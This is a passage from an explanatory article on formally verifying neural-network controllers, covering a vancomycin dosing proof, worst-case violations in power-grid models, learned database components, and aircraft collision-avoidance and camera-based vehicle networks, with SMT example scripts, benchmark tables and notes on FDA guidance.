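A language called Vehicle connects the two halves. The researchers state the property once, and Vehicle translates it into queries for Marabou and definitions for Rocq, which keeps the two versions consistent. Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom without checking it, so an error in Marabou or Vehicle could invalidate the theorem.

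Such a link can fail if the network is checked with different values from those in the Rocq file. The command printed by Daggitt and colleagues sets kₐ to 3.5 and kₑ to 4.5, the reverse of the Rocq values. With the printed values, the same dose has a peak about 22% lower, so a network could pass that check and still violate the property in the Rocq file. This may be only a misprint, because Vehicle stores the values it checks and reuses them for Rocq.

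### What the theorem omits

The theorem does not rule out underdosing, since a network that never gave any vancomycin would satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients because they wanted to show that a network could meet the specification.

The same kind of query can include a minimum. In the simplified example, a clinician might want to keep the level between 10 and 20. The network in the script fails, because at a level of 18 it gives no dose and the level drops to 9. A network whose dose raises the level by 15 − 0.5c passes, because the next level is always 15.

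No such minimum would be achievable for the patient in the Rocq file. Doses are 2 units of time apart, and by then less than 1% of a dose's peak remains. With a limit of 30, the level just before each dose would be below 0.3. The theorem is useful because doses can accumulate, but they hardly do in this patient. A patient who clears the drug slowly would be a harder and more relevant test for the network.

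The theorem's total also includes only the doses that the controller has given. If a patient arrives with vancomycin already in the blood, it affects the first dose but isn't counted in the total. This gap looks fixable, because after its peak the earlier drug only decays, and the same induction could include it.

### From the model to a patient

The proof is about an equation that a patient's drug levels may not follow. The equation describes a drug taken by mouth, but for severe infections hospitals give vancomycin into a vein, because the gut absorbs very little of it. Sirman and colleagues also used a one-compartment model to keep the proof manageable, and they acknowledge that models with several compartments describe vancomycin more accurately.

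The proof also depends on the model's constants. The simulator that produced the training data adjusts the volume V to a patient's age and weight, but the verified property uses one fixed V because the adjustment would make the property nonlinear. If the true volume is 8 instead of 10, every dose raises the level by 25% more than the proof assumes. A dose that should raise a patient's level from 15 to 30 would raise it to 33.75. Kidney function can also change during treatment, and if kₑ falls by half, the peak of each dose rises by about a third.

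In Sirman and colleagues' equation, the body removes the drug at a rate proportional to its level, so the contributions of the separate doses add up exactly, leaving no margin to absorb these errors. They describe the sum as an overestimate because the body removes the drug faster at higher levels, but the equation already includes that effect.

Measurement error uses up the margin in another way. The theorem assumes that the network receives the true concentration. If the true level is 17 and the laboratory reports 15, the network may give a dose that adds 15, for a total of 32. A user can include such errors by giving the reading its own variable. For the simplified example, the script would need these changes:

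```
(declare-const m Real)                       ; reading, mg/L
(assert (>= m 0.0))
(assert (<= (- c 2.0) m (+ c 2.0)))          ; error of at most 2
(assert (not (<= 0.0 (+ (* 0.5 c) (rise m)) 20.0)))
```

The last line replaces the old negated requirement. The answer is still "unsat", though the highest possible next level increases from 18 to 19. Daggitt and colleagues allow for sensor error in their other example, a car in a crosswind, but not in the medical one.

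Marabou checks every input in the permitted ranges, so training the network on simulated data does not weaken the safety theorem. But the simulated data limits what anyone can conclude about treatment, because the network learned from a rule applied to simulated patients. The simulator also uses the same drug equation as the proof, so an error in that equation would affect both.

The permitted ranges are narrow for a hospital ward. Many healthy adults have fewer than 7,500 white cells per microlitre, so a patient who recovers could leave the proven range. This problem doesn't arise in the simulator, which keeps temperature and white cell count within fixed limits. A real device would need a rule for readings outside the range, such as handing control to a clinician.

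The Rocq file also contains no units, and neither Marabou nor Rocq could have detected a unit error. Sirman and colleagues give concentrations in millimoles per litre but presumably meant milligrams, since 30 millimoles of vancomycin weigh about 43 grams and doctors work with levels of tens of milligrams per litre.

### Other medical controllers

Insulin can also accumulate if a second dose arrives before the first has finished acting, a problem known as insulin stacking. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this while the controller runs. For each candidate dose, a learned model of the patient predicts blood glucose over a fixed period. The system penalizes the dose if the prediction comes too close to the low-glucose limit of 70 milligrams per decilitre or the high-glucose limit of 180, which leaves a margin for prediction errors.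 Vancomycert has no such margin, but the insulin system provides no proof, and its predictions cover only the fixed period.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021) studies a surgical robot that pulls tissue aside. It uses a verification tool to measure how often the robot's trained controllers violate a set of safety properties. The average violation rate was 27% after ordinary training and 3.07% after training that penalized violations. Controllers trained on only some of the properties never violated those, but did much worse on the others. A developer therefore can't assume that training for one safety property helps with the rest.

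*Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (2023) reports that all 300 controllers trained with a standard method violated one of its safety properties. The property concerns camera images whose upper part is very bright, where the robot has no need to steer upwards. The researchers suggest that such images were rare in training. A test set with the same gap would probably have missed the fault, whereas the verifier could construct the missing images. The checks covered only single decisions, so passing them would not guarantee a controller's safety over a whole procedure.

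### What regulators ask for

In the United States, a manufacturer of an automatic dosing device would look to the FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). It covers equipment that measures a patient and adjusts treatment automatically, such as insulin pumps and anaesthesia machines. It lists bench, computational, animal and clinical testing as forms of performance evidence, but not formal proof.

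The closest match is a short section on analytical assessments, which use a mathematical model of the patient to evaluate performance and stability. A manufacturer could submit a theorem like Vancomycert's under that heading. FDA would then want the manufacturer to explain the simplifying assumptions and how the device's safety features make up for them.

Several other recommendations apply to the weak points of the vancomycin case. FDA asks manufacturers to account for differences between patients, changes within one patient, and sensors that are inaccurate, slow or drifting, and to compare the patient model with independent data not used to build it. It also expects the model used for evaluation to generally differ from the one used for design, and often to be more detailed. Sirman and colleagues used the same drug equation for both.

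A solver could supply some of the evidence. The FDA suggests showing that a device meets its specifications across every combination of its adjustable settings. It also suggests limiting the total amount of a drug, including what the patient has received but not yet responded to. A manufacturer could write both as constraints for the solver.

In its 2023 guidance, FDA asks manufacturers to describe the model, its training and how well the data represent the intended patients, but does not aim to give specific advice on machine learning. FDA published a separate draft on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the draft's main expectations as a clear description of the model, validation on representative populations, attention to bias and monitoring after release. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor,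 2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when FDA made finishing it a priority for the coming year.

Rules for updating a model are further along. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final and covers changes to AI software that a manufacturer plans in advance. The one-dose check would suit such a plan well because the manufacturer could rerun Marabou after each retraining and reject any network that fails.

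## Infrastructure: bounding the worst error of a power-grid model

Power-grid operators must constantly decide how much each generator should produce. Optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest settings that meet demand without overloading any equipment. The full version, for alternating current (AC), is nonlinear and slow to solve, and operators need solutions more often as wind and solar power make supply less predictable.

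A neural network can learn to predict the solution from the loads (the power that customers draw). In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained such networks for grids with 57 to 793 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect). The fastest network was about 60,000 times faster than a conventional solver, and average costs were within about 4% of the solver's.

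A conventional solver treats the equipment limits as constraints, but a network only imitates the solver's solutions. A small error can push a generator past its capacity, overheat a line or move a voltage out of its permitted range. A line can often tolerate a slight overload for a while but not a large one, so researchers look for the worst-case constraint violation, the largest amount by which any permitted input makes the model exceed a limit.

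### One generator and one line

Suppose a model sets a generator's output to 0.6 of the total load, and generators elsewhere supply the rest. Customers next to the generator use 20 MW, and a line with a 50 MW limit carries the generator's remaining output.

```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const load Real)                    ; total load, MW
(define-fun line () Real                     ; flow on the line, MW
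  (- (* 0.6 load) 20.0))
(assert (>= load 20.0))

(push 1)
(assert (<= load 116.0))
(assert (not (<= line 50.0)))
(check-sat)                                  ; unsat
(pop 1)

(push 1)
(assert (<= load 120.0))
(assert (not (<= line 50.0)))
(check-sat)                                  ; sat, for instance load = 120.0
(pop 1)
```

The first answer proves that the line stays within its limit for every load from 20 to 116 MW. The proof would work up to 116.7 MW, where the generator produces 70 MW and the line carries exactly 50. At a load of 120 MW, the generator produces 72 MW and the line carries 52. Replacing 50 with 52 in the second query changes the answer to "unsat", so the worst-case violation for loads up to 120 MW is 2 MW.

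### The ml4acopf benchmark

VNN-COMP, the yearly competition of neural-network verifiers, uses a benchmark called ml4acopf that asks this kind of question about AC models. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory proposed it. It covers four kinds of constraint:

- Power balance: the power supplied at each bus equals the power that flows out along its lines.
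- Thermal limits: no line carries more than it can without overheating.
- Generation bounds: each generator stays within its limits for active power, which does useful work, and reactive power, which flows back and forth and helps to hold the voltage up.
- Voltage bounds: the voltage at each bus stays within its permitted range.

Each of the 69 problems starts from a load profile for which a valid solution exists and lets the loads vary around it. The verifier has to prove that the violation stays below a threshold for all these variations. A proof therefore covers only loads near that profile, and the prediction may still break a limit by less than the threshold.

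The power on an AC line depends on products of voltages and on the sine and cosine of the angle between them. VNN-LIB could not express sines and cosines, so the designers built the physics into the network. The first part of each network predicts the solution, using only weighted sums and ReLU. The second part calculates how much that prediction violates each constraint, so the specification only has to compare the result with the threshold. An operator would deploy only the first part. If the second part contained a wrong formula, a verifier would prove a statement about the wrong physics.

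The benchmark was already in use by the time of *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still placed it in the extended track, for problems that fewer than half the teams had voted to include. In 2026 it was in the regular track, and Ladner and colleagues report these results for the four best tools:

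| Verifier | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 60 | 6 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 45 | 3 | 21 |
| PyRAT | 34 | 6 | 29 |

α,β-CROWN, which also won the competition overall, needed less than three seconds for more than 50 of the problems, and 308 seconds for the slowest one it solved. These networks have up to 680,000 parameters and 402 inputs, so verifiers can now handle AC models of useful size, at least near a given load profile.

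The designers chose the problems so that a simple attack, which nudges the loads step by step towards a violation, would not easily succeed. Six of the networks' predictions could still break the threshold, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for each in under 0.6 seconds. SobolBox, which relies on sampling and optimization, found three of the six.

### Exact worst cases for simpler models

A proof around one load profile does not show how badly the model can perform over a whole day. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) shows this for direct-current (DC) models. Despite their name, these models describe ordinary AC grids, but they hold the size of every voltage constant, which makes the flow on each line a linear function of generation and load. ReLU is then the only nonlinear element, so a mixed-integer program can describe the neural network and the grid together.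 The program finds the largest possible violation rather than only checking whether one exists.

Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. Venzke and colleagues compared the worst case over this whole range with the largest violation among the 100,000 load patterns they had used to train and test the networks. The table gives averages over five networks for each grid, in megawatts:

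| Buses | Generator limits, samples | Generator limits, worst case | Line limits, samples | Line limits, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

For the 118-bus grid, the worst line overload was almost 33 times the largest overload in the samples. These networks' average error was only 0.31% of the generators' range, so an engineer who saw only ordinary test scores would have had little reason to worry.

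Many of the worst violations had the same cause. The network does not predict the output of one generator, called the slack generator. This generator has to make up any shortfall left by the others, so their prediction errors all add up there. In 18 of the 35 trained networks, the worst generator violation occurred at the slack generator, and in 24 the worst line overload was on a line connected to it.

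The calculations took an average of about five minutes on a laptop, but the networks had only 150 neurons, with 80% of the weights set to zero. It is harder to calculate how far the prediction can be from the true optimum, because the program must also include the conditions for optimality. For the 162-bus and 300-bus grids, the solver did not finish that calculation within three hours.

Venzke and colleagues call their guarantees exact, but one shortcut weakens this claim. If a neuron was active for every sampled load pattern, or inactive for every one, they fixed it in that state, which removed more than half of the neurons' on-off choices. Another load pattern might still switch such a neuron, and the program does not model that case correctly. The true worst case could therefore be larger than the table shows, and the proof that no load overloads a line in the 57-bus grid has the same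 gap. Fixing only neurons whose computed range excludes a switch would close this gap.

The worst cases lay at the edge of the permitted range, which suggests that an operator could reduce the worst errors by training the model on a wider range of loads than it will meet in use. When Venzke and colleagues narrowed the range from 60–100% to 68–92% without retraining, every worst case they examined on three of the grids fell below a fifth of its original value.

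*Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021), a follow-up on the same kind of grid, reports that penalizing violations of the generator limits during training cut the worst-case generator violation by at least 25%.

### Bounds for alternating current

The mixed-integer method does not extend easily to AC. With products of voltages and currents, the program becomes quadratic as well as mixed-integer, and often intractable. Giraud and colleagues used α,β-CROWN instead, which answers only yes or no to a given threshold. To get a number, they ran it in a binary search. For the small example with loads up to 120 MW, the search could start with a violation between 0 and 8 MW:

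1. Is the violation always at most 4 MW? The verifier proves it, so the upper end drops to 4.
2. Is it always at most 2 MW? The verifier proves this too, and the upper end drops to 2.
3. Is it always at most 1 MW? The verifier returns a load of 120 MW, with a violation of 2 MW. The lower end rises to 2 and the search is over.

If the verifier runs out of time on a question, the search moves on to a higher threshold. The final upper end is still a proven bound, but it may be far above the true worst case.

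Giraud and colleagues compared two designs. In the first, a network predicts the generator settings and a conventional program calculates the resulting flows and voltages. This guarantees power balance but is only 40 to 140 times faster than solving the full problem. The verifier cannot compute bounds through the program's repeated calculations, so it can check only the generators' active power and voltage. In the second design, a network predicts the voltage at every bus, and fixed formulas use these voltages to calculate all the flows. This design is at least 6,780 times faster, and the verifier can check limits on generators, lines and voltages across the grid.

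They also trained a second version of each network with an extra penalty, namely the worst-case violation that CROWN computes for the current weights. CROWN needs linear bounds, so they enclosed each product of two variables between planes. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, for example, then xy is at most x and at most y, and at least 0 and at least x + y − 1. For the voltage network on the largest grid, the penalty made training about 1.4 times longer and had these effects:

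| Limit (793 buses) | Ordinary training: largest in tests | Ordinary training: proven bound | With penalty: largest in tests | With penalty: proven bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator active power | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |
| Generator reactive power | 0.39 | 3,559 | 0.54 | 6.72 |
| Bus voltage | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The figures are per unit, which means multiples of a reference value. For voltage, 1 is the nominal level.

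The table supports a narrower claim than the large reduction in worst-case violations that Giraud and colleagues report. The true worst case lies between the largest violation in the tests and the proven bound. The penalty greatly reduced the bounds, but the violations in the tests stayed the same or grew, so much of the improvement may come from networks that are easier to bound rather than safer. Tighter bounds are still useful to an operator who needs a guarantee. However, a voltage that could be off by 35% of its nominal level is too much for a real grid, and Giraud and colleagues agree that the figure may have to come down. On the 57-bus grid, they proved that no load in the range overloads a line.

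Generator violations are less serious than line violations because an operator can cut a generator's setting back to its limit but can't directly set the flow on a line.

The voltage network may predict voltages that imply a different demand from the real one, and Giraud and colleagues did not include power balance among the limits they verified. On the 793-bus grid, the version trained with the penalty matched 98.7% of active demand across the system, but only 84.9% on average at individual loads. The real grid has to deliver what customers draw, so its voltages and flows will differ from the predicted ones that the proof covers. The ml4acopf benchmark does include power balance, but only near chosen load profiles.

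Small voltage errors can also cause large errors in current. Giraud and colleagues calculate that on a line with very low resistance to alternating current, a voltage error of 0.01 per unit can produce a current error of about 50 per unit.

### When the grid changes

Venzke and colleagues assume that the layout of the grid is fixed. Suppose that in the small example two identical lines share the flow, each with a limit of 50 MW. At a load of 120 MW each line carries 26 MW, and a solver proves that both stay well below the limit. If a storm takes out one line, the other carries 52 MW, which is over its limit. The model still proposes the same generation, because its only input is the load. An operator would need a separate query for each layout that might occur, such as the full grid and the grid with any one line missing.

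The range of loads leaves out other emergencies. Venzke and colleagues stopped at 100% of the maximum because above it the problem often has no solution unless the operator disconnects customers. The range also includes combinations of loads that might never happen. If every load can vary independently, the worst case may combine a very high load in one street with a very low one in the next. Their method accepts any linear constraints on the loads, so a user with good evidence that such combinations do not occur could rule them out.

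These checks also treat each prediction separately, but real generators have limits on how fast they can change their output. Giraud and colleagues list these ramping limits as future work. Checking them requires a query with two copies of the model, one for the current load and one for the load at the next decision. If the load in the small example can change by 30 MW between decisions, the generator's setting can change by 18 MW. The check would fail for a generator that can change its output by only 15 MW in that time.

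### Learned parts of computer systems

Comparing two copies of a model is also useful for computer systems, where developers have begun to replace some hand-written components with neural networks. (Language models write configuration code for such systems too, but a solver would check each file and not the model.) The NN4Sys benchmark in VNN-COMP contains eleven networks for three tasks:

| Component | What the network predicts | Properties |
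|---|---|---|
| Learned index (2 networks) | Where a record lies in a sorted database | Error bound |
| Cardinality estimation (4) | How many rows a query will return | Error bound, monotonicity |
| Adaptive bitrate (5) | The quality at which to stream a video | Error bound, monotonicity |

An error bound limits how far a prediction can be from the right answer. If an index's prediction is never off by more than 100 positions, the database will always find the record by searching 100 positions on either side. The specification used to check this bound divides the inputs into intervals and gives a permitted range of outputs for each.

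Monotonicity means that a larger input never leads to a smaller output. A query for everyone aged up to 60 must return at least as many rows as one for everyone up to 50, so its estimated row count should be at least as high.

A network can meet an error bound and still fail this requirement. Suppose a table lists 500 people, spread evenly over the ages from 0 to 50. The network below estimates how many are at most a given age, and for ages up to 100 it is never off by more than 100 rows:

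```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(define-fun relu ((z Real)) Real (ite (>= z 0.0) z 0.0))
(define-fun rows ((age Real)) Real           ; estimated number of rows
  (- (* 10.0 age) (relu (- (* 12.0 age) 600.0))))
(declare-const a Real)
(declare-const b Real)
(assert (<= 0.0 a b 100.0))
(assert (not (<= (rows a) (rows b))))
(check-sat)                                  ; sat, for instance a = 50.0, b = 100.0
```

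The estimate is 500 rows for ages up to 50 but only 400 for ages up to 100. A database that plans queries using such estimates could rank the broader query as less work.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 194 problems in NN4Sys. Vibecheck proved 184, PyRAT 163 and NeuralSAT 121, and no other tool proved more than 37. Some of these networks have 37 million parameters, but they have at most 308 inputs. Every property held, so the benchmark does not measure how well the tools find faults.

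The designers also simplified the systems to make them suitable for the competition. A real learned index can consist of many small networks arranged in a tree, where the first network's prediction determines which network to use next. Most verifiers cannot easily handle this switch, so the designers trained one larger network instead. The proofs apply to that network, and a database that uses the tree would need its own proofs.

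## Aircraft and vehicles: from collision advisories to camera images

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on neural networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its developers originally stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table, which need less than 3 megabytes in total. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network gives an answer for every combination of distance, angle and speed, including those between the simulated ones.

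Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading relative to one's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system selects a network based on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine. The selected network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees a second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees a second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

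### A head-on encounter in constraints

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The third is that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". In VNN-LIB 2.0, after the opening line that gives the version, it looks like this:

```
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input  X real [5])
  (declare-output Y real [5]))               ; Y[0]: clear of conflict
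(assert (>= X[0] 1500.0))                    ; distance, feet
(assert (<= X[0] 1800.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -0.06))                     ; direction, radians
(assert (<= X[1] 0.06))
(assert (>= X[2] 3.10))                      ; relative heading, radians
(assert (<= X[2] 3.141592))
(assert (>= X[3] 980.0))                     ; own speed, feet a second
(assert (<= X[3] 1200.0))
(assert (>= X[4] 960.0))                     ; intruder's speed
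(assert (<= X[4] 1200.0))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))                      ; the violation
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[2]))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[3]))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[4]))
```

A relative heading of π radians means the aircraft fly in opposite directions. The last four lines describe a case in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score or ties for it. If the developers trained the network on rescaled inputs, the user has to rescale these bounds in the same way.

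### From days to seconds

In 2017, some of these checks took days. The first property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks in a total of about 110 hours and did not finish the other four. Properties 5 to 10 each concern one network. The table compares Reluplex's times with those that Ladner and colleagues report for Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers built with the AI coding tool Claude Code in two months:

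| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Vibecheck, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Intruder near and coming from the left: strong right | proved, 5.4 hours | proved, 6 seconds |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | proved, 50 hours | proved, 8 seconds |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | unfinished | violated, 2 seconds |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previously weak left: weak left or clear of conflict | violated, 11 hours | violated, 1 second |
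| 9. Intruder nearby, previously weak right: strong left | proved, 28 hours | proved, 5 seconds |
| 10. Intruder far away: clear of conflict | proved, 5.5 hours | proved, 5 seconds |

Vibecheck ran on a graphics processor, so better algorithms are only part of the reason for the difference.

The 2026 competition included 186 checks, consisting of properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and six checks of other properties, and allowed 116 seconds for each. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each decided all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that tries an attack and then bound propagation without branching, decided 92. About half of the checks are therefore easy by current standards, and the rest need more than one round of bound propagation.

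A counterexample does not always mean that a network is faulty. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of the 36 networks they checked, but later judged this behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may still score turning best even when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8, by contrast, revealed a disagreement between the network and the original table. The disagreement had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The solver returned "sat" both times, and people had to decide whether to change the requirement or the model.

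### Why a correct advisory is not enough

The head-on property covers aircraft that approach each other at 1,940 feet a second or more, so they close 1,800 feet in less than a second. Even an immediate strong turn would move the aircraft only about 22 feet to the side in that time. A network could therefore satisfy the property in every case and still have given bad advice during the preceding minute. The property also rules out only "clear of conflict", so the network may advise a turn in either direction. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the advisories prevents collisions.

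To answer that question, a verifier has to follow the network and the physics together, which researchers call closed-loop verification:

1. Start with a set of possible states, such as a range of positions and speeds.
2. Bound the network's output over the whole set.
3. Apply the equations of motion until the network's next decision. The result is a new set that contains every state the system could have reached.
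4. Check that the new set does not overlap the unsafe states, then repeat from step 2.

An inductive invariant, like the one in the vancomycin proof, would avoid the growing approximation errors, but finding one for a manoeuvring aircraft can be hard.

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition, includes a category for closed-loop systems with neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) performed on the category's twelve benchmarks. One benchmark is VerticalCAS, a system related to ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. It has nine networks of 100 hidden neurons each and issues one of nine advisories every second.

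At the start, the intruder is 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft, which is descending towards it. The requirement is that the vertical gap exceeds 100 feet after each of the next ten seconds. An advisory such as "do not descend" lets the pilot choose among three accelerations, but the tools did not cover every sequence of choices. They assumed that the pilot always takes the middle one or always the one that brings the aircraft closest together. CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on all eight cases:

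| Initial descent (feet a second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

A violation may be the network's fault, or the starting state may already be hopeless. Z3 can tell these apart without the network. The strongest acceleration available to the pilot is a third of gravity, about 10.73 feet per second squared. The script below rounds this up and asks whether any accelerations keep the gap large enough for two seconds:

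```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const h0 Real)                      ; intruder's relative height, feet
(declare-const a1 Real)                      ; acceleration, first second
(declare-const a2 Real)                      ; acceleration, second second
(define-fun h1 () Real (- (+ h0 28.5) (* 0.5 a1)))
(define-fun v1 () Real (- a1 28.5))          ; climb rate after one second
(define-fun h2 () Real (- h1 v1 (* 0.5 a2)))

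(assert (<= (- 133.0) h0 (- 129.0)))
(assert (<= (- 10.74) a1 10.74))
(assert (<= (- 10.74) a2 10.74))
(assert (or (< h1 (- 100.0)) (> h1 100.0)))  ; gap after one second
(assert (or (< h2 (- 100.0)) (> h2 100.0)))  ; gap after two seconds
(check-sat)                                  ; unsat
```

This query searches for a way to meet the requirement, so "unsat" means that no network could meet it from an initial descent of 28.5 feet a second. At 25.5 feet a second, even the strongest possible climb leaves a gap of only 99.5 feet after two seconds if the intruder starts 129 feet below. The violations in the last two rows are therefore not evidence against the networks. At 22.5 feet a second, the outcome depends on how hard the pilot pulls up.

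In *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021), Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues report that they used "safeability" concepts to narrow the range of inputs they had to check for a neural network for avoiding aircraft collisions. Their team at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory also wrote a library that translates small ReLU networks into SMT constraints.

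A proof of the VerticalCAS requirement also does not cover the moment when the aircraft pass each other. The benchmark starts 25 seconds before they lose horizontal separation and stops ten seconds later. A violation is therefore not yet a near mid-air collision, which means that the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

### What the closed-loop tools proved

Across all twelve benchmarks, the tools reached these results:

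| Result | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| At least one tool proved every requirement | cruise control, a simple car model, robot navigation, quadrotor, attitude control of a rigid body, single pendulum, a cart with a rotating weight |
| Some cases proved, others violated | VerticalCAS, double pendulum |
| Violated | a simple aircraft model |
| Proved only for a smaller set of starting states | spacecraft docking, a pole balanced on a cart |

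All four tools proved the cruise-control requirement, each within about three seconds. A network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car travelling at about 30 m/s. Another car, 79 to 100 metres ahead, suddenly brakes at 2 m/s². The gap must stay at least 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. The proof covers five seconds of driving, after which the car in front is still moving at about 23 m/s. If that car brakes to a standstill, the proof doesn't cover most of the manoeuvre.

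How often a controller acts can change the verification result. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the network issues a command every 0.05 seconds, which holds until the next one. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the requirement with this timing. immrax, which models the network as reacting continuously, found a violation with the same network. A developer who changes how often a controller runs therefore has to verify the system again.

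The training method can make a controller much easier to verify. For the robot that must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the ordinary way. It took 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. JuliaReach could verify only the second controller.

The docking benchmark remained unsolved for the full set of starting states. A spacecraft has to keep its speed below a limit that shrinks as it approaches its target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit. The starting states also leave almost no margin, because the fastest permitted start from the nearest permitted position has a speed of 0.396 and the limit there is 0.403. Simulations looked safe, but even a small overestimate of the reachable speeds exceeds the limit. JuliaReach succeeded with half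 the range of initial speeds in each direction.

For the quadrotor, CORA finished in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs, so they are far smaller than the largest networks that tools can verify in isolation.

### No formula for a pedestrian

A requirement such as "if a pedestrian is within 20 metres, brake" is easy to write when another component reports the pedestrian's distance, but much harder to write for a network that receives camera images. Even a small colour image of 52 by 52 pixels consists of 8,112 numbers. Developers train a network because nobody has a formula for identifying which combinations of those numbers show a pedestrian. Researchers therefore verify substitutes for the real requirement.

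The most common substitute is local robustness to small changes in the pixels. The traffic-sign benchmark in VNN-COMP checks this property for three networks, two of which classify over 95% of German test images correctly. It uses three images for each network and five sizes of change, which gives 45 cases. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of them, and no tool proved any of the other nine. Average accuracy predicted poorly how the networks respond to small, deliberate changes.

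The tools did better on a simplified object detector based on YOLO, a widely used family of models. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 cases, and no tool found a counterexample. The property requires only that at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the original object with enough confidence, so a detector that also reported pedestrians who weren't there would still pass.

The usual specification, which lets each pixel vary independently, also describes camera motion poorly, because many pixels change together when a camera moves. The MetaRoom benchmark calculates how much each pixel can change when an indoor camera turns slightly or shifts by a tiny distance, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 cases and found six counterexamples. Because the specification still gives every pixel its own range, a counterexample may combine values that no single camera position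 would produce. A proof does cover all the real views if the calculated ranges are correct.

### Putting an image generator before the controller

Another approach replaces the thousands of pixel inputs with a few inputs that describe the scene. Researchers train a second network, the generator, to produce camera images from these inputs, then connect its output to the controller and verify the two as one network.

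In VNN-COMP's aircraft-taxiing benchmark, a generator produces camera images from four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the taxiway's centre line, its heading error, and two latent variables that represent changes in the surroundings and range from −0.8 to 0.8. The controller steers using these images. The specification divides the states into regions and requires the controller's output in each to stay within a set margin of a linear formula. A closed-loop analysis can then use the formula and its margin in place of the images and the network.

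The permitted output depends on the input, which the first version of VNN-LIB could not express. The designers therefore added connections that copy the inputs to the output, followed by a layer that calculates the difference from the formula. In 2026, most tools decided all 60 cases, proving 59 and finding a counterexample for the other.

These proofs cover every image that the generator can produce from the permitted inputs. To apply them to a real aircraft, someone has to show that the generator can produce the images the aircraft's camera will capture. Two latent variables have to account for every difference in light, weather and pavement. If the training photographs contained no wet taxiways, the generator may never produce reflections from wet pavement, and the proof would not cover images that contain them.

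The generator must also place the features of each scene correctly. Suppose it draws the centre line half a metre too far to the left for some values of the latent variables. The solver then checks the controller's response to the wrong position, and a controller that would steer correctly from a real image may fail. A bad controller can also pass if the generator's error cancels its own.

In a related VNN-COMP benchmark, one network generates an image of a vehicle at a requested distance in front of a car's camera, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The estimate must stay close to the requested distance. α,β-CROWN proved this in 8 of the 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. Each counterexample could be due to a bad image or a bad estimate, and the solver's result does not show which.

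Developers can take photographs that they did not use to train the generator and measure how far each one is from the nearest generated image. They can then allow pixel changes of that size to the generated images, although the problem then has thousands of inputs again. Because the comparison covers only a sample of photographs, the claim about real images depends on statistics as well as a proof.

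### Evidence from industry

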